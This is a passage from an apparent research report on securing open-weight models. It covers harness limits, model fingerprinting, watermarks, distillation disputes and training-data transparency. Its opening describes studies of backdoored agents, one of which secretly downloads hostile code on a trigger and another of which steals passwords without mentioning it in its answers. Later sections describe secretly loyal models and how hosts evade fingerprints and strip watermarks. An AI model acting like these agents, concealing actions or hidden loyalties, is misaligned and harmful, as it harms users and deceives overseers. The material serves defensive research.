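An agent acts through its harness, the software that connects the model to tools, files, passwords and networks. Matsuoka points out that a model on a machine with no network connection can't send data anywhere, even if an attacker trained it to. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agent, which downloads and runs a hostile program when it encounters the trigger, shows how different limits would help:

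| Measure | Effect on the poisoned agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict permissions and network access | The download fails unless its address is on the approved list | The agent misuses access that its job requires |
| Isolate the agent on a disposable machine | The program runs but finds no valuable files or passwords | Someone copies insecure code from the isolated machine into a product |
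| Check each action before it runs | A fixed rule blocks the command or sends it to a person | The action looks normal, or the person approves it out of habit |

The check has to cover the agent's commands as well as its replies. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes another study in which a date-triggered agent stole passwords without mentioning it in its answers. The agent passed standard benchmarks, but monitoring its tool calls could catch the theft. The checker shouldn't be a second copy of the suspect model, since the same trigger could affect both.

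If a company runs the same agent on laptops, build servers and cloud accounts, all of these systems could fail at once. Even if the agents can't touch the backups, the company needs to check any agent memory it restores, because an old copy may contain the instructions that caused the damage. Matsuoka found no public record, up to 5 August 2026, of a complete attack from dormant instructions to destruction across many systems.

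These limits don't help when the harm is in the answer itself. A medical assistant with no tools can still give dangerous advice, so its answers need checking too.

The maker of an open model can recommend all these measures and publish a harness with them enabled by default. But users choose their own harness and can switch off its checks. The permissions are not in the weights, so the maker can't enforce them through the model file. A company that offers a model only through an API can inspect requests and block accounts, though it doesn't control the permissions on a customer's own computer either. An open model's licence could require isolation or human approval, but the maker would rarely learn that someone had ignored it.

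## How can copying or theft of a model be detected?

Investigators can usually tell whether two models are related if they have the weights of both. This is harder when the suspect model can be reached only through an API, and hardest when someone has trained a new model on another model's answers. A positive result shows that the models are connected, but the connection may be legal.

### What counts as theft

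Many disputes over open-weight models concern what people do after downloading them. Some people present a model as their own work. Llama3-V, released in 2024, was a modified copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, but its makers didn't credit the original. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama3-V was withdrawn by its makers after outsiders exposed the connection by testing its answers. Other people break the licence, sometimes just by leaving out a notice. For example, products that use Llama 3 must state that they are "Built with Meta Llama 3".

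Weights can also become public without the maker's consent. In 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. It turned out to be an internal model that the French company Mistral had shared privately with early users.

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs, so it requires no access to the other model's weights. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Disputes arise when a company distils a competitor's closed model in breach of the competitor's terms of service, especially if the company then releases the resulting model with open weights.

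### Comparing two sets of weights

Pretraining moves a model's weights far from their random starting values, and fine-tuning usually moves them only slightly further. HuRef, a 2024 method, uses this to identify which model another was derived from. According to *ImF* (2025), it relies on the direction of the weights, treated as one long list of numbers, which stays stable after pretraining. It multiplies certain weight matrices together before comparing them, so that simple rearrangements of the weights don't affect the comparison.

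*REEF* (2024) compares activations instead. The investigator runs both models on the same texts and records their activations in two tables, X and Y, with one row per text. After subtracting each column's average, the simplest version of the similarity score is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means that the two models arrange the texts in the same way internally, and a score near 0 means that the arrangements are unrelated. Reordering the columns doesn't change the score.

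In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026), HuRef and REEF both identified the correct base model for all 48 modified models, which came from six families. Because every model tested was derived from a base model, the test doesn't measure how often either method would wrongly identify a model trained from scratch as derived from another.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, control this error directly. Their test concerns hidden units, the small internal elements that make up each layer, and it has four steps:

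1. Take the same layer from both models and list the weights that feed each hidden unit.
2. Pair every unit in the first model with one in the second, choosing the pairs so that their weights are as similar as possible overall.
3. Measure whether paired units occupy the same positions in their layers.
4. Convert the result into a p-value, assuming that the models are independent, and combine the p-values from all the layers.

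Hidden units start with random weights, and ordinary training does not depend on their order. If two models started separately, units in the same position are therefore not expected to match. Fine-tuning keeps the units in the same order, so the seventh unit of a fine-tuned copy still resembles the seventh unit of the original.

Zhu and colleagues tested every pair among 21 models that share Llama 2 7B's design, 210 pairs in all. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the software to represent. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used in Llama 2's original training. The unrelated models they compared with Llama 2 itself gave p-values between 0.16 and 0.88.

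Tiny p-values matter on a large hub, as very low false-positive rates do for backdoor scanners, because even rare errors add up over many tests. With two million models and a threshold of 10⁻⁸, testing each model against a single original would probably produce no false matches, but comparing every model with every other would take two trillion tests and produce about 20,000 false matches.

A thief can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units, which doesn't change the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues also found changes that evade HuRef. Their more robust test relies on the two weight matrices that many models use to compute each hidden unit. Anyone who reorders one matrix has to reorder the other in the same way or the model stops working. So the test pairs the two models' units twice, once with each matrix's activations, and checks whether the pairings agree.

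The robust test gives no exact p-value, though its scores for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread about as evenly as real p-values would be. It still detected a relative of Llama 2 after the researchers replaced any one of its 32 main processing blocks with one trained from scratch, but they didn't replace all 32 at once. The test also works on models with different designs, and it identified which layers Meta had used from Llama 3.1 8B to build the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

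Neither version can distinguish a model's parent from its sibling, because two models fine-tuned from the same base also match. Both classify a distilled model as independent, because it starts from its own random weights.

The tests also showed that Miqu, the leaked Mistral model, is related to Meta's Llama 2 70B. Mistral had built the model on Llama 2, which was not in itself theft because Meta's licence generally allowed this.

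### Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of copying Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen 2.5 14B. Huawei had just released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, and said it had trained the model itself. The accusation appeared in a paper by Yoon, Chun and colleagues, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. They measured how widely the attention weights vary in each layer of both models and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two patterns across layers. They concluded that Huawei had expanded Qwen into a larger model and continued its training.

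Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this. It said that Pangu was not made by further training another company's model, and that Huawei had developed and trained it on its own Ascend chips. The lab acknowledged that some basic components used code from other open-source models, but said it had kept the required copyright notices.

The correlation is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove copying. It is based on only a few numbers per layer, and models with similar designs and training methods might show similar patterns without sharing any weights. A correlation of 0.927 is hard to interpret without knowing the typical correlation between unrelated models. Matching individual hidden units would be much stronger evidence, because models trained independently would not be expected to arrange thousands of them in the same way. Both companies published their weights, so outsiders can attempt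 that comparison.

Even proof that Huawei's model was derived from Qwen 2.5 14B would not settle whether Huawei did anything wrong, because Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets others modify and republish a model if they keep its notices. The wrongdoing would be omitting the notices and misleading people about where the model came from.

### Testing a model through its answers

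An investigator who can only send prompts to a suspected copy can check whether it answers like the original. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) presents a method that counts how often two models' outputs match, then tests whether the suspect agrees with its supposed parent more often than unrelated models do. More than 90% of the pairs it flagged were related, and it found over 80% of the related pairs. On a public hub, where few pairs of models are related, a larger share of the flagged pairs would be unrelated.

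Independent models can also agree because they learned from similar data. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, applied the method to two separately trained versions of Pythia, one trained on The Pile and the other on a deduplicated copy. The two models' outputs matched 79.8% of the time, while the first model matched one of its own fine-tuned descendants only 77.1% of the time. The method gave a p-value of about 0.00001 for the two independent models, which would have led to a confident false accusation of copying.

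Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid this problem by testing for traces of the order in which the original model was trained on its texts. Similar data can't explain such traces. Models tend to memorize recent training texts slightly better than earlier ones. A copy inherits this pattern, so it should predict the later texts slightly better.

Suppose a developer shuffled five passages into one of 120 possible orders and trained a model on them in that order. An unrelated model will predict some passages better than others, but its ranking has a one in 120 chance of matching the training order exactly, so an exact match has a p-value of about 0.008. This holds even if the unrelated model trained on the same five passages, because its developer shuffled them separately. If the original developer had instead sorted the passages from hardest to easiest to predict, any competent model might match the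 order and the p-value would be meaningless.

With many passages, the test uses the rank correlation ρ between each passage's position in training and the probability that the suspect gives it. For n passages, it calculates

t = ρ√((n − 2)/(1 − ρ²))

and looks up how often chance would produce a value that high. Typical correlations were only 0.001 to 0.1, so the test needs many passages. A correlation of 0.01 gives these results:

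| Passages tested | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| 100,000 | 3.2 | 0.0008 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ |

Some passages are easy for any model, which hides the effect of the order. The researchers therefore subtract the score that an unrelated reference model gives each passage. The choice of reference makes a large difference, as their tests on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters show:

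| Reference model | p-value with 4 million tokens | p-value with 20 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.16 | 0.008 |
| Pythia 1.4B, trained in a different order | 0.01 | 8 × 10⁻¹² |
| Pythia 6.9B, trained in a different order | 0.00003 | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ |

Few developers have a second model nearly identical to their own to use as a reference, and those who had to use someone else's model would need far more queries.

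Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models descended from Pythia and OLMo. The p-value was around 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but seven of them (six according to the paper's abstract). Three of the seven were small Pythia models that the test essentially missed. Their later training had made them much worse at predicting ordinary text, so a thief who evaded the test this way would damage the stolen model.

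The test also revealed that one 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was mislabelled. Its developers had listed it as trained on the dataset without duplicates, but its outputs did not match the order of that dataset. They matched the order of the full dataset, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

If the suspect's API returns only text, the investigator can estimate the probabilities by checking whether the model continues each passage correctly. With three million passages and one attempt at each, this method gave a p-value of 0.00016 for an OLMo model. The researchers estimated that a typical test would cost about $180 at OpenAI's May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini.

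The test works even if the training order is public, but someone could then train a new model on the same data in the same order, and the test would flag that model even though it contained none of the original weights. Keeping the order private avoids this problem. A developer who doesn't want to reveal the training data can let an outside auditor run the test on a small part of it, such as the Wikipedia articles.

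Sometimes the investigator has only published text, such as posts from a suspected bot. Kuditipudi and colleagues repeated the last part of a model's training several times with the data in different orders, then checked whether the text fitted the original model better than the retrained versions. For very small models, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the typical p-value was 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or higher. In the small models, the method lost its statistical power once the suspect model had been trained on extra data equal to about 1% of the original pretraining data.

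### Secret questions and hosts who evade them

A developer can also plant a fingerprint before release by training the model to give a secret answer to a secret question. This fingerprint is a harmless backdoor, and ordinary modifications to the model often remove it. In the comparison where HuRef and REEF scored perfectly, two planted fingerprints produced their secret answers only 52.1% and 58.3% of the time.

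Someone who wants to hide a stolen model can do much more. Nasery and colleagues considered a host who has the weights, offers the model through an API, and knows how the fingerprinting method works but not the owner's secret. They found four weaknesses in ten published methods, three of which use natural quirks of the model instead of planted answers:

| What exposes the fingerprint | What the host can do |
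|---|---|
| The owner looks for an exact answer | Avoid the model's most likely opening words |
| The model is unusually certain of the secret answer | Change only the answers with that unusual certainty |
| The secret question looks like gibberish | Filter out gibberish |
| The fingerprint leaves a pattern in ordinary answers | Learn the pattern and suppress it |

The attacks defeated every fingerprint check for eight of the methods. For the other two, they defeated 94% and 65% of checks, so the abstract's claim that they completely bypassed all ten is too strong. The most resistant method adds a statistical watermark to answers on chosen subjects. In general, the host could evade detection and still offer ordinary customers a useful model.

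The training-order test was not one of the ten. Its prompts are ordinary passages, so a filter for gibberish wouldn't catch them, but a host might notice millions of short queries or add noise to the answers. *Stemma* (2026), another test that needs only the suspect model's answers, explicitly assumes that the host is not trying to evade it. A test that works under that assumption is useful for catching careless relabelling, but its results are weak evidence that it would catch a determined thief.

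### Watermarks in open weights

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that someone with the right key can detect. Companies that run closed models can add the watermark as the model generates text. Anyone who downloads an open model can turn that step off, so the developer has to build the watermark into the weights.

One method, GaussMark, adds a small random number to each of a chosen set of weights. The owner keeps the list of added numbers, ε, as the key. To check a text x, the owner calculates

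Z = (ε · g) / (σ‖g‖)

where σ is the typical size of the added numbers and g lists how the log-probability of x changes with each of the chosen weights. If the text has nothing to do with the key, Z will be above 4 only about once in 30,000 texts. Text from the watermarked model tends to score higher, because the added numbers made its wording slightly more likely.

Users of open models routinely change the weights in ways that can weaken this signal. One way is to average models, as in Chen and colleagues' backdoor repair. Averaging a watermarked model equally with its unmarked original halves the numbers the watermark added to the weights. An expected Z of 4 would fall to roughly 2, a score that unrelated text exceeds about once in 44 tries. The owner would need about four times as much text to restore the original confidence.

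In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested the available watermarking methods against four common changes to a model: merging, fine-tuning, pruning, and quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. Most watermarks survived some of these changes, but none survived all four. One method, Unremovable, adds a layer that popular open models don't have, so a user can remove the watermark by disabling that layer.

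*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) presents a newer method that trains the watermark to withstand merging. The watermark survived several merging techniques and repeated merges, while a standard watermark did not. This would help an owner trace models that hobbyists merge without intending to remove the watermark. A thief could still try to remove it by fine-tuning the model or using a method designed for this watermark.

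### Watermarks that pass to a distilled model

Tests that compare weights can't detect distillation, but a watermark in the original model's answers may carry over to the student model. If the watermark slightly favours certain words, a student trained on those answers learns the same preference. Researchers call such a watermark radioactive because it leaves a trace in models trained on the watermarked text.

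*TextSeal* (2026) describes how to look for the trace when the student's weights are available. The investigator shows the student part of a watermarked answer and records which token it predicts next, then repeats this throughout the text. If the key favours half of all tokens, an unaffected student should pick a favoured token about 5,000 times in 10,000 predictions. Picking one 5,300 times would give a p-value of about one in a billion. The investigator counts each short context only once, because a student that was only copying from the text in front of it could otherwise appear to have learned the watermark. All three watermarks in the study passed clearly to the student.

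A model trained on another model's watermarked text can show a trace of the watermark even if that text was a small part of its training data. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) reports p-values below 10⁻⁵ when only 1% of the training data was watermarked, provided the owner knew which texts were used to train the suspect model. With 10% watermarked and access to the suspect model's weights, the p-value fell below 10⁻¹⁰.

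A watermark can pass from a model to its student through scores alone. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the original model scored the student's answers but generated none for it to copy, and the student still acquired a detectable pattern. The pattern remained detectable after further ordinary training, though targeted removal weakened it more.

The main problem is deliberate removal. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) tested ways to remove the watermark from a student model while keeping the knowledge it gained from its teacher. Rewriting the training answers to target the watermark removed it, and so did correcting for the watermark as the trained student generated text. The second method also preserved what the student had learned. A radioactive watermark can therefore catch a distiller who doesn't expect it, but its absence doesn't prove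 that a model wasn't distilled.

A positive result can also have an innocent explanation. AI-written text is widespread on the web, so a developer could train on another company's watermarked text from public pages or a bought dataset. The test shows that the student was trained on watermarked text, but not who collected it or whether they broke an agreement.

### The distillation accusations

In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models. In the peer-review record of their *Nature* paper on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek's researchers later denied training R1 on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages that might contain AI-written text.

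The accusations became more specific in 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, it accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). US agencies including the National Security Agency named six Chinese companies in an advisory on 8 September, and OpenAI publicly accused Moonshot later that month (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

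Sixteen million answers of 1,000 tokens each would total 16 billion tokens, which is tiny compared with pretraining but very large for post-training. Anthropic argues that the danger goes beyond lost business, because a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities without the safeguards that restrict them in Claude.

Chinese commentators dispute both the substance of Anthropic's distillation claims and its motive for making them. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian calls distillation a common industry technique and accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" to protect its position. Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper's request for comment. China's government has warned of countermeasures if the United States tries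 to constrain Chinese models.

Distillation is common, but that doesn't rebut the charge of using fraudulent accounts. The public evidence, though, comes mostly from the accusers, whose account records outsiders can't see. Those records may be good evidence that somebody broke the terms of service, but they don't show which answers a company used for training or how much those answers improved its models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the disclosures don't measure how much China's AI industry depends on distillation.

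Watermarks might provide some of the missing evidence in future. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced in August that new Claude models would watermark their text, to comply with EU law rather than to catch distillers. The exchanges in the February and June accusations took place before this announcement. The watermark also leaves less of a pattern in code, which has fewer interchangeable words and is one of the things a competitor would most want to copy.

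### Making copying harder

Before release, a developer can protect a model's weights by limiting access to them and watching for large transfers. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter takes up about 140 gigabytes, so a cap on outgoing data could slow a thief down. These measures don't stop an authorised recipient from leaking a copy, as happened with Miqu.

A company that runs a closed model can limit how many questions each customer asks. But the accounts in Anthropic's first accusation averaged about 670 exchanges each, which may not look unusual for a busy customer, so detecting the campaign requires linking accounts that appear separate. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, adds that competitors can buy conversations from third parties, which is harder to stop than direct collection.

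The company can also make its answers less useful for training, for instance by summarising the model's reasoning instead of showing it in full. Honest customers then lose information that could help them check an answer. Query limits and altered answers don't work for an open-weight model, because anyone can run it privately and collect as many complete answers as they like.

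## What do developers of open models do today?

Developers of the most widely used open-weight models publish the weights, a licence and a broad description of the training data. A few research groups also publish the data and the code used to filter it. Both kinds of developer rarely report poisoning tests or sign their model files.

Many more users now rely on these choices. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that open-weight models' share of traffic on Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists eight open-weight models among the ten most used on OpenRouter, a similar service. Chinese developers built seven of the eight.

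### Six releases compared

In this table, "none found" means the developer's public documents don't appear to cover the item. The developer may have done the work privately.

| Release | Training data | List of sources | Filtering code | Signed files | Poisoning tests | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | Published for every stage | Yes | Yes | None found | None found | Apache 2.0 |
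| Gemma 4 (Google) | Undisclosed | Broad categories | None found | None found | None found | Apache 2.0 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Undisclosed | Broad categories | None found | None found | None found | Apache 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | Undisclosed | Broad categories | None found | None found | None found | MIT |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | Undisclosed | None found | None found | None found | None found | Apache 2.0 |
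| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | Undisclosed | None found | None found | None found | None found | Alibaba's own |

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues released both the final training mix and the pool of 9 trillion tokens from which they chose the pretraining text, so outsiders can compare the documents that were included with those that weren't. For the next stage of training, on 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text, they list the size of each source. Questions and answers made from Reddit posts, for example, supplied 5.9% of the tokens. If someone discovered that poisoners had targeted Reddit, anyone could look up how much of this mix was at risk.

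The Allen Institute's newest fully open release is small enough for others to retrain. *Introducing Olmicro* presents five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with their data, code and 1,707 checkpoints. The smallest takes about a day to pretrain on eight Nvidia B300 chips, or 192 chip-hours. Olmo 3's largest model took about 1.4 million chip-hours on older chips. A university could therefore repeat the smallest run with and without poisoned data. That run uses 423 billion tokens, more than the largest training set in Souly and colleagues' experiments, so it would be a good test of whether more clean text weakens a backdoor.

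DeepSeek publishes far more about its engineering than about its data. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the design of a 1.6-trillion-parameter model in great detail, but identifies the more than 32 trillion training tokens only by category, such as mathematics, code, web pages and long documents. DeepSeek removed mass-produced and templated web pages because training on too much machine-written text can degrade a model. That filter might catch thousands of near-identical poisoned pages, but probably not a few hundred individually written ones.

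DeepSeek's researchers also wrote software that makes the model's calculations repeatable bit for bit. This removes one obstacle to checking a model by retraining it, but outsiders don't have the data to do so.

With Gemma 4, Google loosened the model's licence but published less about its training data. Gemma 4 is the first generation released under Apache 2.0, as Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced. Kili Technology, which sells data services to AI developers, points out that the technical report covers the pretraining data in one sentence. The report is also the first for a Gemma generation to give no token count.

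The training-data summary that EU law requires adds little. In it, Google describes the video data as datasets "containing a sequence of image frames", which is true of any video. AIAL, a research group in Dublin that assesses these summaries, gave this one two C grades. NVIDIA, which also hosts the model, reports on its page that the data went through filters for child sexual abuse material, sensitive data, quality and safety, but doesn't explain there how the filters worked or how much they removed.

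Some developers also hold back earlier versions of a model. Ettinger and colleagues note that Alibaba did not release the base version of Qwen 3 32B, the model before post-training. Scanners like Khilar's need a base model for comparison, so they can't examine what Alibaba's own post-training changed.

### Licences and signatures

Four of the six releases use Apache 2.0 and one uses the similarly permissive MIT licence. The Qwen family no longer uses Apache 2.0 throughout, although *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists it among the Apache models. Alibaba released the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 under Apache 2.0 in August, according to TMTPost's *阿里开源Qwen3.8，千问大模型全球下载超30亿次*, but Qwen lists a custom licence for the 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship.

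Custom licences often apply mainly to large businesses. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for instance, requires companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. Lambert adds that courts have not tested many of these terms, and that rules requiring users to display a model's name have mostly failed. The terms for earlier Gemma models let Google restrict use remotely, which would have been hard to enforce against someone running a copy offline.

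A permissive licence can also allow a developer to explain less about how it made a model, because the EU AI Act has exemptions for free and open-source models. In *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*, Constantin (2026) argues that another recent Qwen model's licence matters more under the Act than its design does.

Model signing may spread more easily now that Nvidia, which already signs the models in its own catalogue, owns Hugging Face. Gillin reports that Nvidia bought the company in September 2026 for nearly $13 billion. Hugging Face hosts more than three million models, most of them from other developers. The UK AI Security Institute expects the main barrier to tracing models to be building checks into the platforms that distribute them. Nvidia is now well placed to build those checks into Hugging Face, though it would have to persuade outside developers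 to sign their files.

### The transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the newest edition of an annual scorecard, rates companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing, and how people used their models after release.

The fall partly reflects a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) raised the standard for several indicators, added new ones on how companies acquire data, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. The two averages therefore cover different questions and different groups of companies.

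However, scores also dropped sharply at companies that the researchers had rated before. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*. Both companies have released well-known open-weight models, so publishing weights evidently doesn't guarantee openness about anything else. These overall scores also cover subjects unrelated to data, such as economic impact.

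Mozilla examined sixteen notable models, all openly released, and found that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The sample evidently excludes fully open projects such as Apertus, since Mozilla's introduction praises a Swiss national model whose makers released everything. Full openness is therefore possible, but the companies behind the best-known models have not chosen it.

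### What the advice recommends

Official and academic advice agrees that developers should examine training data closely but differs on what they should look for. The UK AI Security Institute considers data curation one of the two most important measures for open-weight models, along with audits by people with full access to the model. It mostly uses "curation" to mean removing text on dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons. Casper and colleagues also begin their 16 open technical problems with curation, for the same reason. They leave out data provenance because it applies to closed models as much as open ones.

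A developer could follow both sets of advice and still train on a poisoned page about bicycle repair.

Security agencies concentrate more on tampering. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies recommend recording where data came from, checking hashes and signing changes to datasets. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its taxonomy of attacks, also recommends that dataset publishers provide hashes so that downloaders can detect swapped web content. Like model signatures, these checks don't detect poison that was present from the start.

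Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) goes further. The research organisation worries about secret loyalties, in which a model covertly serves a particular person or group, either all the time or after receiving a password. It fears that a secretly loyal model could pass the loyalty on to its successors once AI systems can do most AI research. It proposes experiments in which one team tries to plant such a loyalty and another tries to find it, under three levels of security:

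| Plan | Prevent anyone from swapping the deployed model | Audit the trained model | Keep a tamper-proof record of all training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |

Forethought suspects that leading AI companies are at Plan C. It expects that Plan B will not be enough in the long run, and recommends Plan A as the most effective protection.

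These plans assume that one company controls the running model, which makes them harder to apply to open weights. An open model runs on many people's machines, so each user has to check for a swapped file. Forethought suggests training in a master password that overrides any hidden one and inserting it whenever the model runs, but the maker of an open model couldn't make users include it. Forethought also wants defenders to have the last chance to retrain the model after any attack, but once a model is openly released, an attacker can always change it again.

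### How much of this is tested, and what it costs

The UK AI Security Institute calls its ratings the "best guesses" of its technical researchers. To support filtering, it cites an experiment it helped to run, *Deep Ignorance*, in which filtering resisted harmful fine-tuning more than ten times as well as defences added after training. The filters targeted text about a dangerous subject, so the result is not evidence that curation stops poisoning.

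Casper and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which filtering was ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss. They find it hard to explain why filtering failed there but succeeded in other experiments, because developers often don't report how much data they removed or how much computing power they used for filtering. Developers may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, when they would have to start again.

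In a note it calls rough, Forethought would put about 55% of additional research effort into Plan B, 40% into Plan A and 5% into Plan C. Forethought based this split on its guesses about which security measures companies will adopt and how soon, not on measured success rates. The experiments it proposed had yet to be run.

The costs are easier to estimate for some measures than others. The figures below come from experiments described earlier, apart from the storage estimate.

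| Measure | Evidence that it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filter out a dangerous subject | Strong in one experiment on biology, but a failure on gpt-oss | Under 1% of training computing, and possibly a second training run |
| Audit a model by trying to fine-tune it for harm | Reveals which safeguards break, but only under the attacks tried | Over $200,000 for the biology test and its datasets |
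| Record a hash for every document | Reliably exposes later changes | About 100 gigabytes for Olmo 3's web pages |
| Record and spot-check every training step | A working system on models of up to 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more training time |

Storing a 32-byte hash for each of the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's final mix would take about 100 GB, which is less than the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model. Storage space is therefore not a good reason to avoid keeping records, but developers would still have to design the system, protect it from insiders and keep it accurate as the data change.

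A fine-tuning audit also needs little computing. The longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used about 300 million tokens, 0.05% of the number used to train the model. Most of the expense is in the specialist questions and training material, which several developers could share.

### Does publishing data and filters help attackers?

The main objection to full openness is that attackers can study a published pipeline and test attacks on it. The evidence suggests that this helps some attackers much more than others. An attacker who controls a whole page could read FineWeb's filtering rules and easily find a format change like the one that got most of Zhang and colleagues' nonsense pages through filtering. But feedback from Olmo 3's filters did not significantly help Graf and colleagues get planted comments through, because whether a comment got through depended mostly on the rest of the page.

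Attackers can use a published list of sources to choose which sites to target. Olmo 3's Wikipedia text dates from March 2023, so nobody can poison that copy by editing Wikipedia now. But the list could still help someone target the next model if its developers return to the same sites. Keeping the list secret offers limited protection, since anyone can guess that a large model's training data include Wikipedia and pages from Common Crawl.

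Supporters of openness reply that outsiders can find faults the developer missed. Graf and colleagues could estimate the risk from planted comments because the Allen Institute had published its filters, and Zhang and colleagues found a nonsense page meant for crawlers by searching FineWeb. Kuditipudi and colleagues discovered that a Pythia model was labelled with the wrong training data. These discoveries helped developers understand their pipelines, but none exposed a malicious backdoor, so Zingg and colleagues' doubt that openness helps find poisoned models is still partly justified.

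Secrecy can also leave failures unexplained, as with the failure of filtering on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous science of managing open-weight models will require openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights.

Forethought makes a narrower case for secrecy, suggesting that companies restrict access to details of their poison filters and audits if research shows that attackers gain a large advantage by practising against them. Khilar's results are an early sign of such an advantage, since an attacker who trained against the scanner's score defeated it every time. But a developer can keep a detector private and still publish the training data, its sources and the ordinary quality filters.

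That seems the best compromise for now. Outsiders could search the data with their own detectors, which an attacker couldn't test an attack against beforehand. The developer could let a trusted auditor examine the private detector, then publish it once a better one replaces it. A hub that scans uploads could do the same, but it would also have to limit repeated attempts. Otherwise, an attacker could keep uploading altered versions of a model and learn from the rejections.
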